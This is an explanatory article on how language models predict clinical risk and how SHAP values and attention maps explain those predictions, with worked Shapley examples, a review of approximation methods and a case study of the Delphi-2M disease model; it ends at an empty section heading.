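# Explaining clinical risk predictions from language models with SHAP and attention maps, and the effect on clinicians' trust

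## Language models that predict clinical risk, and what explaining them means

A clinical risk prediction estimates how likely a patient is to have a particular outcome, such as death in hospital, readmission within 30 days, or a heart attack in the next ten years. Doctors have long made these estimates with scores that add up a few measurements. More recently, researchers have turned to language models, which learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text and can therefore use doctors' and nurses' notes. An early example is ClinicalBERT, which predicted readmission from hospital notes in 2019.

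Clinicians can check a points score by hand, but they can't do the same for a model with millions or billions of parameters. *Large Language Models in Critical Care Medicine* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reviews 41 papers on intensive care and lists poor interpretability among the main difficulties. Developers commonly respond with SHAP or attention maps. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) divides a prediction among the words or measurements that went into it. An attention map shows how much each piece of the input draws on the others at one step inside the model. Either tool may or may not describe the model accurately. Whether it makes clinicians trust the model is a separate question, as is whether that trust is warranted.

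### From a note to a number

Software cuts a text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In a model of coded health records, a token can stand for a whole medical event, such as a prescription. A language model then represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding tokens, so "discharge" from a wound and "discharge" from hospital get different lists. The default clinical model in *Predicting Post-Traumatic Epilepsy from Clinical Records using Large Language Model Embeddings* (Cui, Swingle and colleagues, 2026) produces lists of 768 numbers, and averaging the lists gives one embedding for a whole paragraph.

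The model outputs a risk score, a number that is higher for patients more likely to have the outcome. The score is usually a probability, which many models compute from the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 10% has log-odds of about −2.2. Contributions can be added on the log-odds scale without pushing the probability below 0 or above 100%. The scale is easy to misread, however, because the same change in log-odds can change the probability by different amounts. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises one patient's risk from 50% to 73%, but another's from 1% to only 2.7%.

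The usual measure of accuracy is the AUC, or AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. What counts as a good AUC depends on the outcome. *Machine Learning Prediction of 90-Day Readmission and Mortality in General Internal Medicine* reports 0.83 for its best model of death and 0.645 for its best model of readmission, and notes that readmission models generally score between 0.60 and 0.70.

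Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed rates. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% go on to have the event. Halving every prediction would make the probabilities wrong but leave the AUC unchanged, because the patients would stay in the same order. Some studies therefore also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better. *Estimating 10-Year Cardiovascular Disease Risk in Primary Prevention* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports both for a model of UK primary care records, with AUCs of 0.744 in men and 0.782 in women, and Brier scores of 0.130 and 0.091. These Brier scores need careful interpretation, because a rarer outcome lowers the score by itself.

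### Five designs

"Language model" covers quite different machinery in this field, and the machinery determines what there is to explain.

An encoder is a language model that produces embeddings instead of text. Developers can fine-tune one by continuing its training on patients whose outcomes they know, so that the encoder and a small final layer adapt together to the task of turning notes into a probability. Xie, Chung and colleagues (2025) built NeonatalBERT this way in *Development and validation of a pre-trained language model for neonatal morbidities*. It estimates the risk of 19 conditions, including sepsis and death, from notes written in the first day of life. On 4,910 babies born in 2021, after the training period, its mean AUC was 0.910, compared with 0.775 for logistic regression on tabular data from the same day. But most of the conditions are rare, and a model can have a high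 AUC for a rare condition while still producing many false alarms. The area under the precision-recall curve, which drops when many of the flagged babies do not have the condition, averaged only 0.291.

Fine-tuning takes data and computing power, so many groups leave the language model frozen. The model turns text into an embedding, and an ordinary classifier turns the embedding into a probability. The veterans' suicide-risk model in *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction* (Levy, Levis and colleagues, 2026) works this way, as does Cui and colleagues' system for predicting which people with a brain injury will develop epilepsy. Cui and colleagues wrote out the records of 256 patients as short paragraphs, embedded the paragraphs, compressed the result to 16 numbers per patient and gave those to XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees.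 The AUC was 0.888, compared with 0.891 for XGBoost on the original table of measurements, so the embeddings did not improve the ranking of patients. They also made the predictions harder to explain. Each of the classifier's 16 inputs is an unlabelled mixture of hundreds of other numbers, so it doesn't help a doctor to learn that the seventh input raised the risk. A further step is needed to attribute the prediction to words in the text.

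Fact extraction avoids that problem. The language model reads the notes and fills in a form, and an ordinary model computes the risk from the form. Kiermeyer, Lenfers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enable prognostic stratification of cancer patients*, used Meta's Llama 4 Scout to extract metastases, other illnesses and yes-or-no items such as pain and impaired mobility for 2,708 people with lung cancer. A survival forest (many decision trees that together predict time to death) then computed the risk from these facts. Its C-index, the counterpart of the AUC for survival times, was 0.72. The same kind of forest scored 0.69 when given embeddings instead, and tumour stage alone scored 0.64. The group also checked calibration by comparing predicted with observed survival.

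A doctor can hold the items on such a form against the chart, which is the attraction of the design. Still, the form is less transparent than it looks:

- Extraction goes wrong sometimes. Against expert annotation of 50 lung cancer patients, the yes-or-no items had an average F1 score of 0.73 (F1 balances missed findings against false ones, and 1 is perfect). Kiermeyer and colleagues warn that such errors can carry through into the risk.
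- A readable name can mislead. Patients whom the language model marked as "high-risk" had *better* survival than others once the statistical analysis allowed for stage and the remaining items.
- The language model also supplied a "survival score" of its own, from 0 to 100. An explanation of the forest can show that this score mattered, but it stops there. Why the language model gave a patient 35 and not 60 remains as obscure as before.

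GPT-type models of coded events use no prose. Each diagnosis, drug or laboratory result becomes a token, and the model learns to predict the next token in a patient's history, much as a chatbot's underlying model learns to predict the next word. Delphi-2M is a prominent example. Given a history, these models output probabilities for the next event, which someone still has to convert into a risk. Solo, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models*, describe the standard method, which is to generate many possible futures for the patient and take the share that contain the outcome. This works poorly for rare outcomes. Suppose an outcome affects one patient in 10,000 and a particular patient has ten times that risk. More than 90% of the time, a set of 100 simulated futures will not contain the outcome at all, and the estimate will be zero, the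 same as for nearly everyone else. One of the remedies that Solo and colleagues propose uses the probability of the outcome at every step, even when the outcome does not occur. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on along a simulated future in which the outcome is not allowed to occur, the risk for that future is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, or one minus the chance of avoiding the outcome at every step. The final estimate averages this over several futures. With either method, the risk summarises many runs of the model, so anyone who wants to divide it among the inputs must first decide which quantity to divide.

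A simpler route is to fit a logistic regression to the event model's embedding of the patient's history. Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders*, did this with CLMBR-T-Base, a model trained on 2.57 million Stanford patient records. Its mean AUC was 0.824 for long hospital stays, readmission and transfer to intensive care. Over a wider set of 15 tasks it scored 0.769, the same as a frozen general-purpose language model given the same records written out in words. Decision trees using simple counts of the codes scored 0.777. A language model is therefore not necessarily more accurate, and where a simpler model does as well, the need to explain the complicated one comes partly from choosing to use it.

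The last type is the general chatbot, which takes notes and an instruction and produces text containing a probability, often with reasons. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ClinicRealm*, asked chatbots to predict death in hospital from notes written in the first 24 hours after admission. DeepSeek-R1 reached an AUC of 0.908 and GPT-5 reached 0.898, both ahead of GatorTron (0.880), a clinical encoder they had fine-tuned for the task. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since the fine-tuned models were given at most 512 tokens per patient and the chatbots up to 8,192. Results vary widely in other studies. When Cui and colleagues gave four chatbot versions all 256 brain-injury patients in a single file, the AUCs ranged from 0.59 to 0.87. Chen, Ruan and Chen (2025), in *Predicting 30-Day Postoperative Mortality and American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status*, prompted a small Llama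 model to predict death after surgery and got an F1 score of 0.04. With worked examples and passages from an anaesthesia textbook in the prompt, the same model scored 0.47, about level with XGBoost at 0.45.

### What an explanation is for

Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, mention several reasons people want explanations of language models, including legal duties to justify a decision, debugging and user trust. In a hospital, three uses of explanations matter most: developers look for errors in the model, clinicians check the prediction for one patient, and vendors or hospitals try to persuade clinicians to use the system.

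These uses can conflict. Before testing their models, Zhu and colleagues deleted words such as "expired" and "deceased" from the notes, because a model could learn the outcome from them. If one such word had remained and the model had relied on it, an explanation that exposed this would help the developer find the fault, and would rightly make any clinician who saw it trust the model less. An explanation of the same prediction that highlighted "septic shock" and "rising lactate" would reassure clinicians and leave the fault in the model.

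A developer may be able to see from a ranking of the most influential factors across 2,708 people that the model behaves sensibly overall. But an oncologist checking a single patient needs to know whether that patient's predicted risk is based on a brain metastasis the patient does not have.

The difference between faithfulness and plausibility underlies these conflicts. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what determined the model's output, and plausible to the extent that it looks reasonable to a person. Researchers can probe faithfulness without consulting a doctor by changing a highlighted word, which should generally change the predicted risk if that word drove the prediction. People can judge plausibility without access to the model. Zhu and colleagues had five clinicians rate the reasons that the best-performing chatbots gave for their predictions. The reasons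 averaged 4.30 out of 5 for accuracy and safety when the chatbots used discharge summaries to predict death, and 2.80 when they predicted readmission. The clinicians had the patient's record, so they could catch an invented illness, but they could not tell whether the stated reasons had produced the prediction. Atakishiyev and colleagues raise the same doubt about language models' written reasoning in general.

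### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

In this section, "trust" means a clinician's stated belief that the system can be depended on, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is how far the clinician's decision follows the system's advice. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Atakishiyev and colleagues define trust as users' willingness to adopt a system and believe its conclusions, which combines an attitude with a readiness to act. Separating the two is clearer because they can differ on a busy ward.

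Suppose a physician is deciding whether a 70-year-old with pneumonia can go to an ordinary ward. She estimates the risk of death at 10%. The model predicts 30%, with a high lactate result highlighted in the notes, so she asks for an intensive care bed. That evening she rates her trust in the system at six out of seven on a questionnaire. Her trust and her reliance are both high. But the lactate result is from an admission two years ago, and somebody had pasted it into today's note. Without it, the model would have predicted 9%, so her reliance was not appropriate. The explanation was still faithful, because the highlighted result was what had raised the prediction, and it was also the entry she needed to check.

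A colleague on the next shift doesn't trust the system, rating it two out of seven, but relies on it anyway because the hospital's protocol sends every patient with a predicted risk above 25% to intensive care. A third doctor thinks highly of the system but checks the date of the lactate result and overrules the advice for this patient. Only the third doctor relied on the system appropriately, and the questionnaire scores would not have distinguished that doctor from the first.

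Appropriate reliance is also harder to measure than trust, because researchers have to establish when the advice was right, which a trust questionnaire doesn't require. A single patient's outcome isn't enough. Among patients with a true 30% risk of death, about seven in ten survive, so one patient's survival doesn't prove that the model was wrong. Researchers need cases where they know the correct answer independently, or errors they planted deliberately.

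## How SHAP divides a prediction among words and records

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a game theory rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Dividing them is difficult because a member's worth depends on who else is on the team. A second goalkeeper, for example, adds little to a team that already has one. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) treated a model's inputs as the team and its prediction as the earnings. Each input's share is its SHAP value. Their free software library, also called SHAP, can explain almost any model, including language models.

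### A worked example

Suppose a patient's note contains three phrases: "metastatic cancer" (A), "hospice discussed" (B) and "walks independently" (C). A model uses the note to estimate the patient's risk of dying within six months. An analyst runs the model on every combination of the phrases.

| Phrases present | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| A | 30% |
| B | 30% |
| C | 6% |
| A and B | 34% |
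| A and C | 22% |
| B and C | 22% |
| A, B and C | 28% |

The whole note raises the prediction from 10% to 28%, leaving 18 percentage points to divide among its phrases. How much of this is due to "metastatic cancer" depends on when the analyst adds it. It raises the predicted risk by 20 points if added first, but by only 4 if added after "hospice discussed", because the two phrases carry much the same information. Shapley's method averages the change each phrase makes across every possible order of adding them.

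| Order of adding | Change from A | Change from B | Change from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | +20 | +4 | −6 |
| A, C, B | +20 | +6 | −8 |
| B, A, C | +4 | +20 | −6 |
| B, C, A | +6 | +20 | −8 |
| C, A, B | +16 | +6 | −4 |
| C, B, A | +6 | +16 | −4 |
| Average | +12 | +12 | −6 |

The Shapley values are therefore +12, +12 and −6, which add up to 18. The usual formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

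$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of input i, and N is the set of all n inputs. S is any combination of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty combination, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The value function, v, gives the model's prediction when only some of the inputs are present. The term in square brackets is the change in the prediction when i is added to S. An exclamation mark means a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! = 1). The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which the members of S, and no other inputs, come before i. For "metastatic cancer", the sum is ⅓ × 20 + ⅙ × 4 + ⅙ × 16 + ⅓ × 6 = 12.

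A simpler method, leave-one-out, deletes each phrase in turn from the full note. Deleting either "metastatic cancer" or "hospice discussed" lowers the risk from 28% to 22%, so each gets +6, and "walks independently" gets −6. These add up to 6, which leaves 12 of the 18 points unexplained. When one of the two alarming phrases is deleted, the other still keeps the risk high, so leave-one-out understates their combined effect.

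### The four axioms

The case for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule with a certain set of properties. Fulop (2024), in *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, lists them as four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the whole difference between the prediction for the full input and the prediction with nothing present.
- Symmetry: two inputs that make the same difference to every combination get the same value, as "metastatic cancer" and "hospice discussed" do above.
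- Null player: an input that never changes the prediction gets zero.
- Additivity: if a developer adds the outputs of two models together, an input's value for the total is the sum of its values for the two models.

Additivity matters for event models that average a risk over several simulated futures, because the SHAP values for the average risk are the averages of the values for the separate futures. The axiom concerns adding models together and does not assume that words act independently, so the formula works however strongly they interact. But the resulting values don't show the interaction. A reader could not tell from a value of +12 that "metastatic cancer" adds 20 points in one context and 4 in another.

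Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula from slightly different properties. One of them, consistency, requires that an input's value not fall when a developer changes the model so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whatever other inputs are present. They show that any other way of dividing a prediction into a sum of contributions breaks consistency or fails to add up to the prediction.

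The axioms determine a unique division of the 18 points once the eight predictions are in the table. Anyone applying SHAP to a language model still has to choose what the inputs are, what to put in place of a missing phrase, and whether to measure the output in percentage points.

### Choosing the units

Unlike a spreadsheet, which is already divided into columns, a note can be divided into tokens, phrases, sentences or paragraphs. By default, the SHAP library uses the model's tokens, so a long medical word may get several values. In "no chest pain", each word gets its own value, and none of the three is easy to interpret alone.

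Adding up the token values does not quite solve this, because the sum can differ from the value the same stretch of text would get as a single unit. SHAP's text display, which colours words red if they push the output up and blue if they push it down, shows this sum when a user clicks on a stretch of text. In the example, the two alarming phrases have values of 12 each, which add up to 24. If the analyst treats them as one phrase, it adds 24 points when it comes first (10% to 34%) and 22 when it comes second (6% to 28%), so its value is the average, 23. The value of "walks independently" also changes, from −6 to −5, although the note and the model are the same.

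In coded health records, the natural unit to mask is a single medical event. But a patient with diabetes may have the same code forty times, and masking one copy will hardly change the prediction. An analyst who wants to know whether diabetes affects the prediction would have to mask all forty together, and perhaps the insulin prescriptions too.

The choice of units also depends on the system's design. Where a language model fills in a form for a separate risk model, the obvious units are the items on the form, and the SHAP values then explain only the risk model. Where a classifier uses embeddings, as in the epilepsy system, the analyst can treat the whole system as one function from text to risk and calculate SHAP values for words by masking them in the input and recording the predicted risk. This requires rerunning the language model for each masked version of the text.

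### Representing text that is absent

The value function requires a prediction for a note with phrases missing, but a model can't process a gap. Lundberg and Lee define the prediction for a partial input as the average of the model's predictions when the present inputs stay fixed and the missing ones vary over the values they might plausibly have had. For a table of measurements, analysts approximate this average by filling the missing columns with values from other patients, but averaging over all the ways a doctor might have completed a note is much harder.

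In practice, most analysts replace the missing text with something fixed. According to SHAP's documentation for text, the software replaces each hidden token with the tokenizer's mask token, or with "…" if the tokenizer has none, and it can collapse a run of hidden tokens into a single mask. It makes one replacement and does no averaging, so the result approximates Lundberg and Lee's definition more loosely than the name SHAP might suggest.

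Deletion is simpler, but it can reverse the meaning of a note. If an analyst deletes "no evidence of" from "no evidence of metastatic cancer", the remaining text describes a much sicker patient. A mask token avoids joining words that were never adjacent, but a heavily masked note may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and a later section covers the errors this can cause. An analyst can also write replacement text. Replacing "walks independently" with "mobility not recorded" measures how much having that information changes the prediction, whereas replacing it with "bedbound" measures how the prediction differs between a mobile patient and a bedbound one.

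The way phrases are hidden also affects the starting point. The 10% in the example is the model's output for a note with all three phrases hidden, which may differ from the average risk of real patients. If deleting the phrases gave 10% and replacing them with mask tokens gave 15%, SHAP would divide 18 percentage points among the phrases with deletion and 13 with mask tokens.

### Choosing the output

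Even a model that outputs a single risk can have more than one set of SHAP values, because analysts often explain the log-odds instead of the probability. The code in SHAP's *Using custom functions and tokenizers*, for instance, converts a text classifier's probabilities to log-odds before computing SHAP values. On that scale the three phrases get about +0.84, +0.84 and −0.42, which sum to 1.25, the difference between the log-odds of 10% and of 28%.

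The ranking is the same on both scales here, but a change in context can make a phrase's effect larger on one scale and smaller on the other. "Walks independently" lowers the risk by 4 percentage points when it is the only phrase and by 8 when "metastatic cancer" is already present, so on this scale its effect is larger for the patient with cancer. In log-odds, it lowers the output by 0.55 in the first case and 0.42 in the second, so its effect is smaller for that patient. Both calculations are correct, but a clinician looking at a coloured note cannot tell which scale produced the colours unless the scale is labelled.

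### Reducing the number of runs

Three phrases need eight runs of the model, one for each combination. Each extra unit doubles the number of runs, so 20 units need 1,048,576. A 500-token note would need a number of runs that is 151 digits long, so any SHAP explanation of a full note is an approximation.

Permutation sampling takes a random selection of the orders:

1. Put the units in a random order.
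2. Start with everything masked and reveal the units one at a time, running the model after each.
3. Credit each unit with the change in the prediction when it appears.
4. Repeat with new orders and average the credits.

With only the first and last orders from the table, the estimates would be +13, +10 and −5. They add up to 18, as the changes along any single order do, but two phrases that should have equal values differ by 3 points. Using more orders reduces the error. For 20 units, 100 orders take about 1,900 runs. *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"* (2023) compares ways of estimating Shapley values for training data, which involve the same arithmetic. Some methods use each run to update the estimates for every unit, so they should need fewer runs. Permutation sampling still does well with few units, because it directly measures the change when one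 unit joins, which is the quantity it averages.

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the problem into a regression:

1. Run the model with everything masked and with everything present. The final values must add up to the difference between these two outputs.
2. Choose a sample of other combinations and run the model on each.
3. Give each combination a weight that depends on its size. For a combination of s units out of n, the weight is (n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)], where C(n, s) is the number of combinations of that size.
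4. Find the numbers φ₁, φ₂ and so on for which "starting risk plus the φ of every unit present" comes closest to the model's outputs, minimising the weighted squared errors.

Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, and with every combination included, the fitted numbers are exactly the Shapley values. For three phrases, all six intermediate combinations have a weight of ⅓, and the fit gives +12, +12 and −6. The fit is poor for some combinations, such as "metastatic cancer" alone, where the fitted sum is 22% but the model predicts 30%. No three numbers could match all eight predictions, because the phrases overlap.

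With 20 units, a combination of one unit or of 19 has a weight of 0.05, while a combination of ten has a weight of about one millionth. Most of the sample should therefore consist of very small and very large combinations. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which applies Shapley values to models that process images and text, explains that a single input's effect is most visible in these combinations. In Lundberg and Lee's tests, Kernel SHAP needed fewer runs than sampling for similar accuracy. The study of image models used a further shortcut, FastSHAP, which trains a second neural network to predict the SHAP values directly. Each new explanation then takes little compute, but the predicted values can be wrong.

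### The grouped method for text

For text, the SHAP library defaults to a method that uses groups. It computes a version of the Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen devised for teams whose members belong to factions. Only some orders count: once one member of a group has arrived, the rest of the group must arrive before anyone else. On a note, the procedure works like this:

1. Join neighbouring tokens into pairs, pairs into larger chunks, and so on up to the whole note, to form a tree.
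2. Split the note into its two largest chunks and treat each as a single unit. Average the change each chunk makes when it comes first and when it comes second.
3. Split each chunk into its two parts and do the same, once with the other chunk masked and once with it present. Average the two results.
4. Continue down the tree to single tokens, or until the permitted number of runs is used up.

If "metastatic cancer" and "hospice discussed" form a group, step 2 gives them +23 jointly and gives "walks independently" −5. Step 3 splits the 23 points equally, so the final values are +11.5, +11.5 and −5, which still add up to 18. If the tree instead groups "hospice discussed" with "walks independently", the values are +13, +11.5 and −6.5. The two alarming phrases affect the model identically but have different values, only because of where the tree divides the note. Symmetry holds only between units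 in equivalent positions in the tree. Fulop points out that the result is properly called the Winter value, which extends Owen's idea to groups within groups, although the library's documentation calls it the Owen value.

There is a reasonable argument for grouping besides speed. Fulop gives an example in which an output of 1 requires input 3 and either input 1 or input 2. The ordinary Shapley values are ⅙, ⅙ and ⅔. If inputs 1 and 2 form a group, they get ¼ each and input 3 gets ½, which Fulop considers closer to how the model works, since the output requires both input 3 and an input from the group. SHAP's documentation similarly argues that a group of closely related inputs gets the credit it would have had as a single unit. In clinical notes, this helps only when the related words are next to each other. A diagnosis that appears in the history, the assessment and the discharge plan ends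 up in three different branches of the grouping hierarchy.

This greatly reduces the number of runs. In SHAP's *_partition.py*, the program that carries out the method, the estimate for a balanced tree of M tokens is M(M − 1) runs, or 380 for 20 tokens. For 500 tokens it is still nearly 250,000, but the default limit is 500. The program splits the chunks with the largest effects first. When it reaches the limit, it divides the credit for each remaining chunk equally among its tokens. A uniformly coloured sentence in a long note may therefore mean only that the program did not split it. SHAP's *Partition explainer* defends leaving credit on chunks of text, where a continuous passage is often a sensible unit, but advises against it for tables. This reasoning suits a sentence about one problem better than a medication list, where one drug out of twelve may have produced the whole effect.

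### Models that answer in words

SHAP assumes that the model's output is a number, but a prompted chatbot produces text, often with slightly different wording each time. If the prompt asks for a probability, the analyst can extract that number from the answer and use it as the value function. Other tasks have no such number. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) argues that Shapley methods come from statistics, need standardised inputs and outputs, and suit tables much better than open-ended text.

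The usual solution is to score each answer by how close it is to the original. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) tests three such scores. One is the log probability of the original answer given the shortened input, which requires access to the model's probabilities. The other two, BERTScore and BARTScore, use separate language models to compare the texts.

Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, offer a method that works on any chatbot, because it needs only the answers:

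1. Split the prompt into tokens or longer pieces and get the chatbot's answer to the full prompt.
2. Make shorter prompts that each leave out one piece, and add a random sample of other combinations.
3. Get an answer to every shortened prompt and measure its similarity to the full answer. The measure counts the words in each answer, gives more weight to rarer words, and compares the proportions.
4. For each piece, take the average similarity of the answers to prompts that included it, and subtract the average for prompts that did not.
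5. Rescale the results and colour the prompt accordingly.

Step 3 is the weak point for clinical risk. "The risk of death is 10%" and "The risk of death is 60%" share nearly all their words, so a phrase that moved the prediction from one to the other could get a low score. The scores also don't show whether a phrase raises or lowers the risk. Removing either "walks independently", which lowers the risk, or "metastatic cancer", which raises it, makes the answer less like the original, so both phrases can get positive values.

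Step 4 does not estimate the Shapley value. *Data Banzhaf* (2022), a paper on valuing training data, proves that subtracting an average "without" from an average "with" cannot give the Shapley value, whatever probabilities are used to draw the combinations. If all combinations are equally likely, the subtraction gives the Banzhaf value, a related measure that does not satisfy efficiency. For the three-phrase note, averaging over all eight combinations gives +11.5, +11.5 and −6.5, which add up to 16.5 instead of 18. The discrepancy is larger if the sample contains only the prompts with one piece missing. The subtraction then gives +6, +6 and −12, which makes "walks independently" the most important phrase in the note.

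Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested their method by inserting random words into everyday prompts, which a good method should score low. On average, real words scored 0.033 higher than inserted ones. The gap was 0.019 when a Llama 3 model rated the words' importance and 0.017 when scores were random. Random scores should show no gap, so the comparison seems noisy, and the method's advantage is modest. They also found that accuracy clearly improved once the sample included about 40% of all combinations. That is practical for a short question, but a prompt split into 20 pieces would require the model to generate more than 400,000 answers.

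The similarly named *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead traces a word in a chatbot's answer back to the source text. It finds places in the source where the preceding words have similar embeddings, predicts the next word from what follows at those places, and uses Shapley's formula to divide credit for the prediction among them. The calculation is fast and needs no random sampling. It could help a doctor find the line in the record that matches a drug name in the answer. But the values explain only this prediction, and the chatbot may have arrived at the word in another way.

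### When the answers vary

Shapley's proofs assume that the same combination of inputs always has the same value. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs on the same prompt can give different answers. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines which axioms still hold when outputs vary in this way.

Efficiency is lost if the analyst requests a new answer from the model every time a combination comes up. In the three-phrase example, the prediction for "metastatic cancer" and "hospice discussed" together is added when calculating the values of those two phrases and subtracted when calculating the value of "walks independently". If the model gives 34% for the first two calculations and 30% for the third, the values become +12, +12 and about −4.7. They add up to 19.3, but the difference to be explained is still 18.

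The simplest remedy is caching, which means running each combination once, storing the answer and reusing it. This fixes the value function, so all the axioms hold again, and it also reduces computation. Naudot and colleagues compare caching with leave-one-out and with a sliding window, which computes Shapley values for a few neighbouring units at a time while keeping everything else present. The table shows which axioms each method satisfies and, by their formulas, how many answers it needs for ten units.

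| Method | Answers for 10 units | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, new answer each time | 10,240 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley value with caching | 1,024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding window of three units | 64 | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | 11 | No | Yes | Yes |

Moving a window of two units across the three-phrase note shows the failure of symmetry. The values are +11, +8 and −7, so the two equivalent phrases get different values because one of them is in the middle. The "Yes" entries for new answers each time mean only that a phrase gets a value of zero *if* it makes no difference in any of the observed runs. With random answers, a phrase that the model ignores will usually make some difference by chance and so get a nonzero value.

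Naudot and colleagues tested the methods by giving GPT-4.1 mini lists of symptoms and asking which disease the patient most likely had. They measured the similarity between the embedding of each answer and the embedding of the answer to the full list. Across lists of different lengths, the cached values stayed close to the uncached Shapley values, the leave-one-out values fluctuated a good deal, and the sliding-window values fell in between. The time needed for the two full methods grew exponentially between four and ten symptoms, and a typical clinical note contains far more units than that.

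Caching stores one random answer per combination and assumes the model would always give it, so the explanation looks more certain than the system is. Satisfying the axioms doesn't prevent this. Averaging several answers per combination reduces the noise, and caching those averages still satisfies the efficiency axiom. With five answers per combination, ten symptoms would take 5,120 calls to the chatbot per patient.

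## What SHAP has shown about clinical language models

A SHAP value explains only the calculation that the analyst reruns with some inputs hidden. In Delphi-2M, a model of coded health records, that calculation is the whole model, from a person's diagnoses to the predicted risk. In several systems that use clinical notes, the analyst reruns only the last stage, so SHAP doesn't explain the language model's part.

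### Delphi-2M

In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Delphi-2M on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a long-running British health study. The model takes a list of a person's diagnoses, with the age at which each was first recorded, plus their sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking. It predicts a daily rate for death and for each of more than 1,000 diseases.

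The group used the SHAP library's grouped method and replaced hidden diagnoses with a "no event" token. They had inserted this token about once every five years during training to break up long gaps, so a partly hidden history still resembles the training data. Because sex has no neutral replacement, they swapped in the opposite sex, so its SHAP value measures the difference between the sexes.

The SHAP values are on a logarithmic scale, so they add up while their effects on the predicted rate multiply. A value of 0.7 doubles the rate and a value of 1.1 triples it, so a person with both has six times the rate. In one participant, a series of digestive diseases raised the predicted rate of pancreatic cancer 19-fold just before doctors diagnosed it at age 68. The cancer diagnosis then raised the predicted death rate almost 10,000-fold. Clinicians need to know the starting risk to interpret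 these ratios. If it were 1 in 5,000 per year, 19 times that would still be only about 0.4%. The researchers also chose a participant who did get the cancer, so this case can't show how many people with a similar increase never do.

They then computed SHAP values for 100,639 participants whose records they had kept out of training, and averaged the effect of each diagnosis on the rate of each later one. Most effects were increases, usually between diseases in the same chapter of the International Classification of Diseases. Ten years after a diagnosis, the effects were much weaker. The cluster of pregnancy-related conditions had vanished by then, but mental disorders still raised the rates of other mental disorders.

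The effects were often symmetrical, with one disease raising the predicted rate of a second about as much as the second raised that of the first. Shmatko and colleagues attribute this to the model's embeddings, which place diagnoses that occur together close to each other. Cause and effect do not run equally in both directions, so the symmetry supports the group's warning against reading the SHAP values as causes that doctors could act on.

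The most convincing results concern time. A cancer diagnosis kept raising the predicted death rate for years, with its effect halving over several years. The effect of septicaemia (blood poisoning) dropped sharply, almost back to the population average. The group checked this pattern without using the model:

1. They matched each person who had the diagnosis with five people of the same age and sex.
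2. They estimated how deaths accumulated in both groups with the Nelson–Aalen estimator, a standard method that adds up, over time, the share of those still at risk who die.
3. They converted the curves to death rates and took the ratio at each point after diagnosis.

These ratios agreed with the SHAP values. The model's attention maps showed the same contrast, with later steps drawing on cancer tokens for long periods and on septicaemia tokens only briefly. The Nelson–Aalen estimates are the stronger check because they come straight from the records, and their agreement with the SHAP values shows that the model learned a real pattern. The attention maps come from the same model as the SHAP values, so the two could agree even if the model were wrong about the disease.

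### A pattern in the paperwork

UK Biobank combines hospital records, general practice records, registries and participants' own reports, but some people lack one or more of these sources. A person without linked hospital records will seem never to have had diseases that are recorded mostly in hospitals. Delphi-2M learned this pattern, and its predicted rates for diseases found only in hospital records were on average ten times higher in people who already had some other hospital record. For septicaemia, where 93% of diagnoses come from hospitals, the predicted rate was eight times higher in people with any other hospital data.

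The artefact also appeared in the averaged SHAP values. When Shmatko and colleagues sorted diseases by the source of most of their records, diseases had more influence on predictions of others from the same source. Some of this effect may be real, since people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, but they conclude that some of it comes from the way UK Biobank collected its data.

The explanation for a single patient's prediction would probably not have revealed the problem. If it showed that a hospital-recorded hip fracture raised the risk of septicaemia, that would be medically plausible, and a doctor would have no reason to suspect that part of the effect came simply from there being a hospital record.

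The group had noticed a related problem before training. UK Biobank recruited only living people, so its data contain no deaths before recruitment, which is also when it recorded smoking, drinking and weight. A model could therefore learn that death becomes possible only after a smoking entry. To prevent this, the group randomly shifted the dates of these entries by between 20 years earlier and 40 years later. They think this probably also weakened the true effects, so a small SHAP value for smoking in Delphi-2M is poor evidence that smoking matters little.

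### From embedding numbers back to words

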